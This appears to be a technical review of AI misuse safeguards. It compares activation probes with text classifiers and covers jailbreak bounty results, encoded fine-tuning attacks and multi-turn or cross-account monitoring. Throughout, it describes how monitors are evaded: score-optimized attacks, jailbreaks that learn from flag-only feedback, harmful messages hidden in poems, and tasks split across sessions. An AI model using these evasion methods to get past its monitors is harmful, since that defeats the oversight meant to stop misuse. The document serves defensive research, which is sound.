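Optimized attacks have defeated activation monitors in research settings by making the activations look harmless, as *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) notes. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) tested an attack with full access against a probe that detects when a small open model follows instructions planted in its input. At a 5% false positive rate, the attack reduced the probe's detection rate from 100% to 47.5%. The detection rate of a separate text classifier, which the attack didn't target, fell only from 62.5% to 60%. The test may have been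 small, since all four figures would fit a set of 40 prompts.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compared adaptive attacks, which were chosen to lower a probe's score, with attacks that ignored the score. On a Llama model, the probe caught every attack of two non-adaptive types but only 65% of the adaptive attacks. On a Mistral model, a more specialised probe caught none of the adaptive attacks.

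When Anthropic announced its probe system, it said that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's output much more easily than its internal representations. Given these results, that claim doesn't hold for an attacker who can see the probe's score. It may hold for ordinary users of Claude, who see neither the score nor the activations, but the announcement doesn't describe a test of it.

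Hiding the score isn't enough by itself. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attack that defeated Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers by learning only whether the system flagged each request. The search triggered many flags, so the paper recommends monitoring requests in batches too. Anthropic's system flagged 0.05% of traffic in its shadow deployment. At that rate, 2,000 ordinary requests would produce about one flag, so an account with hundreds would stand out.

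### Google's jailbreaks and narrative rewrites

Kramár and colleagues tested their hacking probes on two sets of adversarial prompts, neither of which they used in training. They made the first set by applying a list of publicly known jailbreaks to their short hacking requests, which gave 17,108 prompts. For the second, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each request as a narrative with the same aim, which gave 431 prompts.

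| Classifier | Known jailbreaks missed | Narrative rewrites missed | Harmless security requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.74% | 20.65% | 14.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.64% | 33.87% | 6.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 10.64% | 41.76% | 25.50% |
| Selected probe | 2.41% | 42.46% | 6.71% |
| Selected design, stricter threshold | 7.67% | 69.61% | 2.01% |
| Selected design, MultiMax aggregation | 3.58% | 22.97% | 12.75% |
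| AlphaEvolve, final program | 11.28% | 27.61% | 5.37% |
| Mean linear probe | 70.48% | 47.56% | 11.41% |

The selected probe missed far fewer known jailbreaks than Flash but about twice as many rewrites. One likely reason is that some known jailbreaks add text around an intact harmful request. The added text dilutes the score of the mean probe, which missed 70% of the same prompts, but not the score of the selected probe, which responds to a short suspicious passage. A narrative may contain no such passage, so a classifier has to infer the purpose of the whole text.

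However, the reversal doesn't hold across all probes and text classifiers. Flash Lite missed about as many rewrites as the selected probe, and the final AlphaEvolve program missed fewer than Pro while flagging fewer harmless security requests. Some of Flash's advantage also comes from flagging more readily. With MultiMax aggregation, the selected design flagged nearly as many harmless security requests as Flash and missed only slightly more rewrites.

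The threshold affects the miss rate much more for rewrites than for known jailbreaks. With the stricter threshold, the selected design's miss rate rose by 5 percentage points on known jailbreaks and by 27 on rewrites. Many rewrites therefore seem to score close to the threshold, where a cascade could pass them to a language model.

Rewriting a harmful request can also make it harmless. If the rewrite keeps its original label in the test, a classifier that correctly clears it is marked wrong. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it got past the monitor and the response to the rewrite was at least as harmful as the response that a Gemini model without safety training gave to the original request. They used a language model to compare the two responses.

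This check depends on the language model's judgement, so some labels may still be wrong. But wrong labels are unlikely to explain the whole gap between the selected probe and Flash. The percentages correspond to 183 misses for the probe and 89 for Flash, a difference of 94. Flash flagged 14% of harmless security requests. At that rate, it would have flagged only about 61 of the 431 rewrites even if all of them had been harmless. However, Flash might flag harmless rewrites more often than ordinary security questions because they might look more suspicious, so the true gap could be smaller than the table suggests.

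Kramár and colleagues suspect labelling errors in the known jailbreaks as well. The 17,108 prompts are variations on fewer than a thousand requests, so they are less informative than the same number of unrelated prompts would be.

Although Kramár and colleagues call the rewrites "adaptive red teaming", the final set contains one rewrite per request, and they didn't tailor it to each probe. In an earlier version, an attacking model had up to ten turns and learned after each one whether it had got past the monitor and whether the response was harmful. The researchers ran this 20 times for each of 100 requests and compared it with simply repeating the first turn. If M of N first turns succeed, the chance of at least one success in T independent repetitions is:

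P = 1 − (1 − M/N)^T

If 4 of 20 attempts succeed, the probability of at least one success in ten repetitions is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. Over the 100 requests, repeating the first turn worked better than using the feedback. In a later variant, the attacker also saw examples of successful and failed attacks from other runs, but did only negligibly better than repetition.

This shows that this particular attacker made poor use of yes-or-no feedback, not that such feedback is useless, because Davies and colleagues succeeded with even less information. The formula also shows why a miss rate for single attempts understates the risk from someone who can retry. How much retrying raises the risk depends on how success varies between requests. If half the requests had a 40% success rate and the other half could never succeed, the average for one attempt would still be 20%, but ten attempts would succeed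 on only about 50% of requests.

Automated attackers can also exploit mistakes in the scoring. When Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to improve the attacking model's instructions, early runs sometimes crashed the servers because the scoring counted a missing response as a success. After they fixed this, the search raised the single-attempt success rate from 20% to 26%. They acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

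### Anthropic's bounty programme

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues invited outsiders to attack both of Anthropic's cascades, the one with two text classifiers and the one with a probe. Participants tried to find a single strategy that would get the protected model to give detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The programme rewarded strategies that worked on many questions because a single answer has limited use. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a researcher who tests AI companies' safeguards, notes that carrying out a harmful process takes many interactions with the model. Rewards went up to $35,000, with less for strategies that worked on fewer questions and a 5% bonus for each especially detailed answer. Anthropic also gave participants earlier questions, with their marking schemes, for practice.

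Language models graded the answers. They first wrote a marking scheme for each question, based on answers from a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score, and a strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if at least six of its eight answers passed.

| | Two text classifiers | Probe and text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 569,000 | about 198,000 |
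| High-risk vulnerabilities | 5 | 1 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | 0.0088 | 0.0051 |
| Time to find a vulnerability | 33 hours on average | 30 hours |
| Strategies that passed on all eight questions | none | none |

The lower rate for the cascade with a probe is weak evidence that the probe made the system more robust. At the other cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 48% chance of one or none if vulnerabilities occurred independently. The two cascades also protected different models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The result is better evidence that adding the probe didn't make the system much easier to break, even though the system used much less compute.

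The rate also isn't the chance that an attempt succeeds, because someone may send thousands of variations while developing one strategy. The researchers estimate that participants spent 1,736 hours attacking the cascade with a probe, or about 114 attempts an hour. Some participants therefore probably automated their work. To exclude people who were using the free access for other purposes, the researchers counted only attempts by users with more than 5% of their requests refused.

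The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak depends on the definition. An early footnote in the paper defines one as a strategy that consistently works on a majority of the target questions in a domain. A high-risk vulnerability works on at least six of eight questions, so the one found in the cascade with a probe appears to meet that definition. The paper's conclusion uses a stricter definition, which requires all eight answers to pass.

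According to another footnote, expert attackers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two text classifiers, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. Thousands of failed attempts by bounty participants therefore didn't mean that such a jailbreak was impossible to find. The researchers don't report a universal jailbreak for the cascade with a probe, but the participants' failure to find one isn't strong evidence that none exists.

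### Measuring effort instead of success

Since determined attackers usually find some weakness, the effort they need can be more informative than whether they succeed. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute says that testers have found vulnerabilities in every system they tried. But for certain kinds of malicious request, the expert effort required differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart.

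In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reports finding no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. The estimated costs for the four models it tested differed by a factor of more than 100. These comparisons cover each model's safeguards as a whole, so they don't show how much a probe contributes.

The effort required also changes when a developer fixes a weakness. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to get past Claude Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a retrained classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. That figure covers only this technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a new one. Anthropic says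 many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so it considers the jailbreak minor.

### What a jailbreak costs in capability

A jailbreak that gets past the monitor can still make the model worse at the task. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured this for two attacks by having Claude Opus 4 answer GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The model got 74.2% right without an attack, and 32.3% and 49% under the two attacks.

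Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the loss is larger than the raw scores suggest. The unimpaired model scored 49.2 points above guessing. One attack cut that margin to 7.3 points, a loss of about 85%, and the other cut it to 24 points, a loss of about half.

Both attacks disguised the request and the response, so the model had to handle the disguise as well as the science. The loss probably varies because some disguises interfere with reasoning more than others. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues consider this variation concerning because attackers can probably find disguises that interfere less.

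*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) supports this concern. The study ran jailbreaks on three Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5, and checked the resulting exchanges with Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier for biology. Elaborate ciphers evaded the classifier 52% to 92% of the time but reduced the model's capability by about a third. Davies and colleagues' attack was the only one that had a high evasion rate and reduced capability little on all three models. Most other jailbreaks rarely evaded the classifier, regardless of how much they reduced capability. The test used 25 harmful prompts, and it isn't direct evidence about probes because it measured evasion of the exchange classifier.

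Capability loss also affects how to interpret the bounty results. A strategy that got past the classifiers but produced vague or incorrect answers wouldn't count as a high-risk vulnerability, because its answers would fail the marking scheme. The bounty figures therefore measure how well the whole system prevents detailed harmful answers, and understate how often attackers got past the classifiers.

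## Whether internal signals catch misuse that text filters miss

A disguised request may look harmless to a text classifier, but the monitored model has to see through the disguise to answer it. This is a reason to expect probes to catch some misuse that text classifiers miss. The argument has three premises:

- To help with a disguised request, the model must work out what the user wants.
- That understanding appears in the model's activations.
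- A probe can read it there.

Good evidence supports the first two, but the third fails in some tests. The conclusion also depends on how good the competing text classifier is.

### What the model has to understand

A model plausibly has to understand a disguised request to give a detailed, correct answer. In an example from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, a riddle uses "winter's breath" to mean hydrochloric acid. A model that describes the right procedure must have identified the acid, even if it never names it. Models that can't follow the disguise tend to be useless to attackers. Youstra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, dropped two complex ciphers from their tests because a 70-billion-parameter model couldn't write harmful answers in them, even after training.

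A model only has to represent enough of a request to answer it. If an attacker asks about one innocuous step of a harmful project, the model can help without ever representing the project.

The second premise is true almost by definition, because a request can affect the response only through the model's activations. In practice, a probe's success depends on where and when the model's understanding of the request appears in them. *NeuroBreak* (2025) trained a linear probe at each layer of a model, and accuracy rose from 76% in early layers to 93% in later ones. Timing matters for a probe that scores only the prompt, because if a question is scattered through a program, the model may not piece it together until it is writing the response.

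He et al. tested whether probes detect misuse better when the model understands the message. They encoded users' messages with five ciphers, such as swapping neighbouring letters or replacing each letter with a number. Llama 3.1 8B couldn't read these ciphers, and probes for biological misuse had AUROCs of only 0.57 to 0.67. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama on encoded conversations and explanations of the encoding rules, the same probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.99 without retraining.

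This is the best evidence for the argument because the messages and probes stayed the same and only the model's ability to read the messages changed.

### Whether a probe recognises a disguised request

The cipher result doesn't show that a probe trained only on plain requests would recognise disguised ones. The attacks that He and colleagues used to train their biology probes already included scattered and obfuscated requests, though not these ciphers.

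Translation seems to have little effect on a probe's performance. A probe that He and colleagues trained only on English exchanges had an AUROC of 0.9988 in English and 0.9966 in other languages. However, the model had learned these languages in its ordinary training, so translation disguises misuse only mildly.

Youstra and colleagues found that training on plain text alone wasn't enough for ciphers. Adding examples from a single family of ciphers greatly improved accuracy on ciphers the probe hadn't seen, and adding more families improved it further. Their plain-text probe did worse than the probes in the other study, possibly because Youstra and colleagues measured accuracy at a threshold. If encoding lowers the scores of harmful and harmless messages equally, accuracy falls but AUROC doesn't.

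A probe can also miss harmful requests that the model interprets correctly. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a linear probe on a middle layer of Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023. The probe flagged 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests. They then ran an automated search for fluent introductory sentences that would make the model comply when placed before the same requests. They ran the search eight times, once against the undefended model and once against each of seven safeguards, producing 800 prompts. Vicuna gave harmful answers to about 74% of them. The probe flagged 30 of the 800 prompts, while a text classifier with 8 billion parameters flagged 786.

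With either safeguard in place, the system refused 26% of a set of harmless requests on similar topics, including 8% that Vicuna refused without a safeguard, so the text classifier wasn't simply stricter. A probe trained for Llama 2, which refuses harmful requests more readily, did better, flagging 94% of the plain requests and 49% of 100 attack prompts.

These attacks left the harmful request readable, so they don't test disguises that a text classifier can't read. But they show that a probe can miss a harmful request even when the model understands it and writes a harmful answer. The added sentences moved the probe's score into the range for harmless prompts. The probe may have partly tracked the model's tendency to refuse, which the search was designed to suppress.

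### What text classifiers gain from the whole exchange

Separate input and output filters can miss code words and questions scattered in fragments because each filter checks only half of the exchange, whereas an exchange classifier checks both halves. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that scattered requests often became detectable once the model started responding, because it reassembled the fragments in ways that resembled ciphers the classifier had learned to block.

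Outside attackers found 2 high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier and 13 in 695,000 queries to the separate filters, so the exchange classifier's rate was about half as high. If the true rates were equal and vulnerabilities occurred independently, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would still happen about 25% of the time. Four of the separate filters' 13 vulnerabilities worked on all eight test questions, and the attackers estimated that these took an average of 27 hours to find. One of the exchange classifier's 2 vulnerabilities also worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

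The exchange classifier was the old input classifier with no further training. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran it on the model's response, as it was generated, as well as on the input. It replaced a smaller model that had classified the responses, so some of the improvement may come from the classifier's size rather than the added context.

A text classifier given the whole exchange can catch much of the misuse that separate input and output filters miss, without access to activations. A probe that beats those separate filters may do so only because the activations it reads reflect both the prompt and the response. To show that internal signals add something, a probe has to outperform a classifier given the whole exchange, or improve its results when the two are combined.

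### Error correlation and combined classifiers

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues made this comparison on recorded attacks. They compared a probe with two exchange classifiers, one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and one from a model about a third of its size. They first measured how similarly the classifiers ranked the attacks, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of exchanges and d is the difference between an exchange's two ranks. Suppose one classifier ranks five exchanges 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, 5. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ is 0.9. If a probe ranks them 2, 5, 1, 3, 4, the sum compared with the first classifier is 16 and ρ is 0.2.

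The probe and the Haiku-based classifier agreed less in their rankings than the two text classifiers did. Averaging the logits of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging those of the two text classifiers. The text-only combination took more compute to run and gave only a modest improvement. The researchers set every system's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, so the combination with the probe didn't gain its advantage by refusing more of them.

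Other research suggests that a second text classifier may add little. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites a finding that language models from different vendors agree in most cases where both are wrong.

How much shared errors matter is easiest to see in a system that flags an exchange if either of two detectors does. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the formula for the share of attacks that get past both:

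joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + φ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If a probe and a text filter each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If the correlation between their misses (φ) is 0.5, the share rises to 5.5%. If the correlation is 1, they miss the same 10%, so using both catches no more attacks than using one.

Correlations between attack outcomes should be compared with a baseline, because some requests are easier to get answered whatever the safeguards. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice on an undefended model, the outcomes correlated at 0.62. No pair of safeguards, each attacked separately, clearly exceeded this. Among pairs that didn't include the text classifier, adjusting for how easily each request succeeded without a safeguard removed 71% of the average correlation. Differences in request difficulty are less of a problem for Anthropic's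 comparison, because all the classifiers scored the same exchanges.

Anthropic's results are still weak evidence that activations contain signals that text classifiers miss. The probe read activations from Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model than either text classifier used, so its errors may have differed because of the model and not because it was a probe. Its training labels were scores from a text classifier fine-tuned from Sonnet 4. That classifier would have been the most informative comparison, but the researchers don't report its results on these attacks. They also chose the weights for each combination using the test attacks, which may slightly exaggerate the gains.

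Averaging two classifiers' scores can help even when both have learned the same thing. If part of each score is random error from training, the errors partly cancel. So two copies of one text classifier, trained from different random seeds, might also do better together than either does alone.

### Encoded misuse in fine-tuned models

Youstra and colleagues studied a case where a probe should have a clear advantage. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. An attacker can use harmless examples to teach the model a secret code, then train it on harmful questions and answers written in that code. The training data looks harmless, but the trained model answers harmful questions in the code even if it refuses them in English.

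The researchers carried out seven such attacks on Llama 3.1 70B. Five used letter, number or grid ciphers, which produce visibly strange text. The other two hid the message in poems by placing one of its words at the start or end of each line. The researchers trained the probe on several fine-tuned versions of the model, using the last token's activation at layer 32. The table shows the share of encoded harmful prompts that each monitor detected.

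| Monitor | Letter, number and grid ciphers | Poems, first words | Poems, last words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 96.8–100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Prompted Claude Sonnet model | 100% | 45.8% | 80.7% |
| Fine-tuned model, judging the input itself | 99.7–99.9% | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |

The probe's advantage over Claude comes entirely from the poems. The researchers had told Claude to watch for encoded messages, so it could flag the visible ciphers without decoding them, but it had much less reason to suspect a poem.

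The training was also unequal, because the probe learned from labelled examples that included first-word poems, while Claude had only an instruction and a few examples. The last-word poems were new to the probe but closely resembled the first-word ones. The only entirely new family was the grid cipher, where Claude detected 100% and the probe 99.5%. The study therefore doesn't show that probes do better than language models on unfamiliar kinds of code.

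A more serious problem is that every encoded prompt was harmful. The harmful training examples came from models the researchers had fine-tuned for attacks, and the harmless ones from models fine-tuned for ordinary purposes. The probe could have learned to recognise encoding, or traces of the attack training, instead of harm. The researchers also found about 100 orthogonal directions that each separated the two groups almost perfectly. They conclude that harm occupies many directions, but the same result could also occur if the groups differed in many ways unrelated to harm.

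A fairer test would include harmless poems sent to the attack-trained models. A probe that flagged those too would be detecting the code or the model rather than misuse. Youstra and colleagues also didn't test attackers who adapt to the probe.

The fine-tuned model had learned the code, and it caught most of the harmful poems when the researchers asked it to assess them in words. Probes are therefore not the only way to use what a model has learned, and Anthropic's self-assessment system works on a similar principle. But a customer who controls the fine-tuning could also train the model to give wrong assessments. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes another alternative to probes, which approximates the effect of fine-tuning on the encoded data and recovers readable harmful instructions.

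### How to test for a real advantage

These results support the claim that probes and text classifiers make different errors, but not the stronger claim that probes detect misuse that no text classifier can. The stronger claim can't be true in general, because a model's activations depend only on its weights and the text it has processed. A text classifier that started as a copy of the monitored model could compute the same activations and make the same judgement. A more realistic evaluation would test whether a probe catches misuse missed by text classifiers that are practical to run.

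An experiment to test whether internal signals catch misuse that text filters miss needs both harmful and harmless exchanges, each in plain and disguised form. Using the same disguises for harmless exchanges would prevent a detector from succeeding just by recognising the disguise. Each harmful request should have a harmless counterpart on the same subject, as in Schwarz's topic-matched tests. The researchers should keep some disguises out of the training data.

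Researchers would then train a probe on the monitored model and fine-tune a copy of that model as a text classifier, giving both the same labelled examples and the same part of each exchange. A second text classifier, trained from another random seed, would show how much adding another classifier of the same kind helps. A smaller text classifier would show whether the probe's advantage comes from using a larger model's activations.

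The researchers would test whether adding the probe to the first text classifier catches more attacks than adding the second text classifier. They would set thresholds so that both pairs flagged the same share of harmless exchanges, including the disguised ones, because a pair could otherwise catch more attacks just by flagging more exchanges of every kind.

Suppose 1,000 attacks succeed against the unguarded model, and the first text classifier misses 50 of them. If adding the probe catches 30 of the 50 and adding the second text classifier catches 28, the probe offers little more than a second text classifier does. If the second text classifier catches only 5, the probe is using information that this kind of text classifier doesn't learn from the same data. The researchers could then check whether a text classifier with more training, or with time to reason about the exchange, catches the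 rest.

He et al. partly tested whether probes catch misuse that text filters miss by comparing a probe with a text classifier, which they made by fine-tuning the monitored model. They scored both with a version of AUROC that emphasizes low false positive rates. On Llama 3.1, the probe and the text classifier scored almost the same on biological misuse (82.2% and 82.4%). The probe did better on chemical weapons (76.3% against 66.4%), and the text classifier did better on high-stakes conversations (74.0% against 66.5%). Both did worse on harmless prompts that mentioned dangerous pathogens and toxins, so both seem to rely partly on keywords. But they report only overall scores, which don't show whether the two detectors missed the same attacks.

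## Misuse spread over many turns or conversations

A user can pursue a harmful goal without sending any single request that looks harmful. One way is gradual escalation, starting with innocuous questions and moving towards the harmful one in small steps. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes one such attack, Crescendo, in which no single turn looks unsafe and the harmful content appears only once the conversation has built up enough context. Another way is decomposition, or splitting a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. The user can send the parts in one conversation, in separate conversations or from separate accounts.

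### Shared and separate contexts

For a probe, the important difference is whether the parts share a context. Suppose a user asks how companies train staff to recognise phishing, then asks for a sample email, then for a version that imitates a particular bank, and finally writes, "Make the link look real." In one conversation, the activations for the last message can reflect everything before it, so a probe can score that message in light of the others. (The same is true when a user scatters a request within one prompt.)

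If the user instead makes each request in a new conversation and pastes in only the text that request needs, the model computes four separate sets of activations. None of them reflects the whole task, and a training manager could have sent an identically worded request for a sample email.

Text classifiers also struggle to recognize misuse from isolated parts of a task. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) split 253 harmful tasks into about six parts each, and three text classifiers judged about 97% of the parts harmless. The figure is high partly because the tasks were meant to split into harmless parts, and the classifiers were used to check that they did.

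In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) used difficult hacking exercises to test how well a language model detects attacks when it reads one transcript at a time. At modest false positive rates, it caught essentially all the attacks whose parts shared a conversation, but only about 20% of those whose parts went to agents with separate contexts.

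### Google's multi-turn tests

Kramár and colleagues tested escalation within one conversation, using synthetic conversations that begin with harmless or ambiguous security questions and become explicitly malicious over several turns. To measure false alarms, they paired these with synthetic harmless conversations that develop in a similar way but never turn malicious. Without these harmless conversations, a probe could get a good result by flagging every long discussion of hacking.

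| Classifier | Malicious conversations missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Moving-average linear probe | 5.41% | 75.41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.51% | 19.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.85% | 13.11% |
| Selected probe | 26.25% | 11.48% |
| AlphaEvolve, final program | 32.05% | 6.56% |
| Attention probe | 35.91% | 3.28% |
| Mean linear probe | 63.32% | 8.20% |

In the first six rows, each classifier misses more attacks than the one above it and flags fewer harmless conversations. Some of the differences may therefore reflect how readily the classifiers flag a conversation rather than how well they distinguish attacks from harmless conversations. The mean linear probe is clearly worse than the attention probe, which misses fewer attacks and flags fewer harmless conversations.

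The percentages fit a test set of 259 malicious and 61 harmless conversations. If so, the selected probe missed 68 attacks and Flash missed 35, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The probe flagged 7 harmless conversations and Flash flagged 12, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the probe's false positive rate is about 6% to 22%.

The probes had seen both kinds of conversation in training, so these misses aren't due to a completely unfamiliar format. But the researchers made the harmless training conversations by joining single-turn ones together, so a probe could have learned that abrupt changes of subject suggest a harmless conversation.

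In every malicious conversation in this test, the user eventually states their aim. A probe could catch many of these conversations from the final turns alone, so the results provide little evidence of how well probes detect users who never state their aim. The researchers also didn't test whether the probes could flag a conversation partway through, before the model had given much help.

### Scoring the change between turns

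Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, designed a probe specifically for conversations. It detects attempts to make an agent disclose private information, which is a different target from harmful misuse, but the attackers steer the conversation gradually in a similar way. After each user turn t, the system takes the activation aₜ at the last token of the prompt, with the whole conversation in context, and calculates how much it has changed:

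vₜ = aₜ − aₜ₋₁

The probe has a list of weights w, trained on these changes. It keeps a running total and flags the conversation if the total exceeds a threshold:

Cₜ = w · v₁ + w · v₂ + … + w · vₜ

The idea is that a steady push in one direction can add up even if each turn looks harmless. But the intermediate activations cancel out of the sum, which leaves:

Cₜ = w · (aₜ − a₀)

The running total is therefore a linear probe's score for the latest activation minus its score at the start of the conversation. It doesn't depend on the activations in between, as Das and Fioretto acknowledge. A conversation that drifts towards a violation and back gets the same total as one that never drifted. If the method beats an ordinary last-token probe, it must be because of how it learns w or because it subtracts the starting score.

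In Das and Fioretto's main comparison, the probe missed no attacks, while Llama Guard missed 65% and flagged every harmless conversation. Llama Guard did worse than guessing, so it was a poor baseline for this task. The test was also small, because Das and Fioretto generated at most 80 attack conversations for the scenario and trained on half of them. Zero misses in 40 would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 7%. Their reported false positive rate of 0.05% can't be a share of conversations, because one false alarm in 40 would already be 2.5%.

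### When the flag comes

A monitor may flag a harmful task split into parts too late to prevent the harm. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) measured when text monitors flag such tasks, using transcripts in which a user gives an agent a harmful task in 3 to 13 parts. For each transcript they defined a harm window, from when the agent first commits to anything harmful to the step that carries out the overall goal.

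In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would be too early, and one at message 71 would be too late. The last column of the table gives the share of harmful transcripts in which the first flag fell inside the window.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUROC | Detection rate at up to 10% false positives | First flag in the window |
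|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The conversation so far, for its overall intent | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The conversation so far, for the agent's current action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations that another step extracted from the conversation | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Reading the whole conversation clearly helps with detection. A monitor that reads only one message still does fairly well, perhaps because the agent wrote that message with the earlier requests in its context. The agent's activations would reflect the same context, but Pramod and colleagues didn't test probes.

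Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. An early flag does less damage than a late one because it still stops the misuse. But the early flags that the researchers inspected often marked preparatory steps that caused no direct harm, and a person reviewing such a flag would have little evidence to judge it by.

The monitors also flagged transcripts in which the agent did no harm. The researchers copied the harmful transcripts and changed each copy so that the agent refuses at the point where it first did something harmful in the original. For most of the models tested, even the monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these copies.

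These results probably overstate how well the monitors would work in practice. A single Gemma model wrote all the agent's messages and simulated its tools, and the users weren't trying to evade a monitor. The 10% limit on false positives is also far above the 0.1% in Anthropic's tests.

### The espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty targets around the world. According to Brown and colleagues' summary, a program outside Claude split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work, such as mapping a system or validating credentials. Anthropic later identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

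Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes another operation, which Anthropic documented in September 2026. It targeted roughly 50 organisations, using an agent that delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. In both cases, information that connected the tasks was outside any one session's activations.

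The two reports show that real attackers divide their work in this way, and the earlier case shows that linking sessions can expose them. The reports don't show how often linking works, because Anthropic can report only the operations it found. They also don't show that a harm probe would have missed every part, since a request to check a batch of credentials might get a high score by itself. In the 2025 campaign, Anthropic made the connection only after the attackers had used the model, so the case is evidence that linking sessions helps with investigation afterwards, but not that it can block misuse in real time.

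### How weak evidence accumulates

A monitor that links an account's requests can combine evidence that is too weak to act on separately. Bayes' rule gives the odds of misuse after n requests:

odds = prior odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

Each L is a likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing that request from an account engaged in misuse divided by the probability of seeing it from a harmless account. Suppose one account in 100,000 is engaged in misuse and each request has a ratio of 1.5. One request raises the probability of misuse from 0.001% to 0.0015%. Twenty requests multiply the odds by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, which raises the probability to about 3%. After 29 requests, it is above 50%.

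A harm probe could provide these likelihood ratios using almost no compute. If half its training examples were harmful and its scores are well calibrated, its logit is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1.5 corresponds to a logit of 0.41, which is far too low to justify flagging a single request. Adding the logits for an account's requests is equivalent to multiplying their likelihood ratios.

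Small errors add up in the same way. If the probe scores each of a harmless user's requests 0.1 too high, the errors over a hundred requests add 10 to the total and multiply the apparent odds of misuse by about 22,000.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that requests are independent once we know whether the account is harmless. In reality, people work on the same project for days, so a security engineer who has sent one suspicious request will probably send more. The formula remains correct if each ratio takes the earlier requests into account:

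Lᵢ = P(request i, given earlier requests and misuse) / P(request i, given earlier requests and no misuse)

Suppose the first request still has a ratio of 1.5, but the other nineteen have ratios of only 1.1 because a harmless engineer who sent the first would probably send them too. The odds then rise about 9-fold, and the probability of misuse is about 0.009%, compared with 3% if the requests are treated as independent.

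The evidence from an account's requests can also be limited. Suppose one harmless account in 1,000 belongs to a professional whose requests look exactly like misuse. A harmless account is then at least a thousandth as likely as a malicious one to produce any given sequence of requests, so the requests can raise the odds of misuse by a factor of at most 1,000. With a prior probability of one in 100,000, the probability of misuse stays below about 1% however many requests the monitor sees.

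Dependence between requests can also strengthen the evidence of misuse. A question about a bank's staff directory and a request to copy a login page might each be ordinary, but few harmless users would send both. Multiplying the requests' separate likelihood ratios would understate this evidence, so a monitor can detect misuse better by evaluating related requests together.

### Linking requests across accounts

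An attacker with many accounts can keep the total for each one low. Brown and colleagues built a monitor that looks for related requests across accounts and decides in real time whether to refuse each new one:

1. A language model gives the request, with its context, a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model converts the text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
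3. The system adds the request to the cluster of earlier requests with the most similar average vector, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
4. If the request is suspicious by itself, or the cluster has gathered enough evidence, a language model reads the most suspicious related requests together and makes the decision.

The system measures a cluster's evidence by adding up its highest suspicion scores. An attacker therefore can't lower the total by padding the operation with ordinary requests, as they could if the system summed all the logits. The system also removes duplicates, so repeating a request doesn't count as new evidence. This handles only the simplest form of dependence between requests, because different requests from one harmless project can still raise the total.

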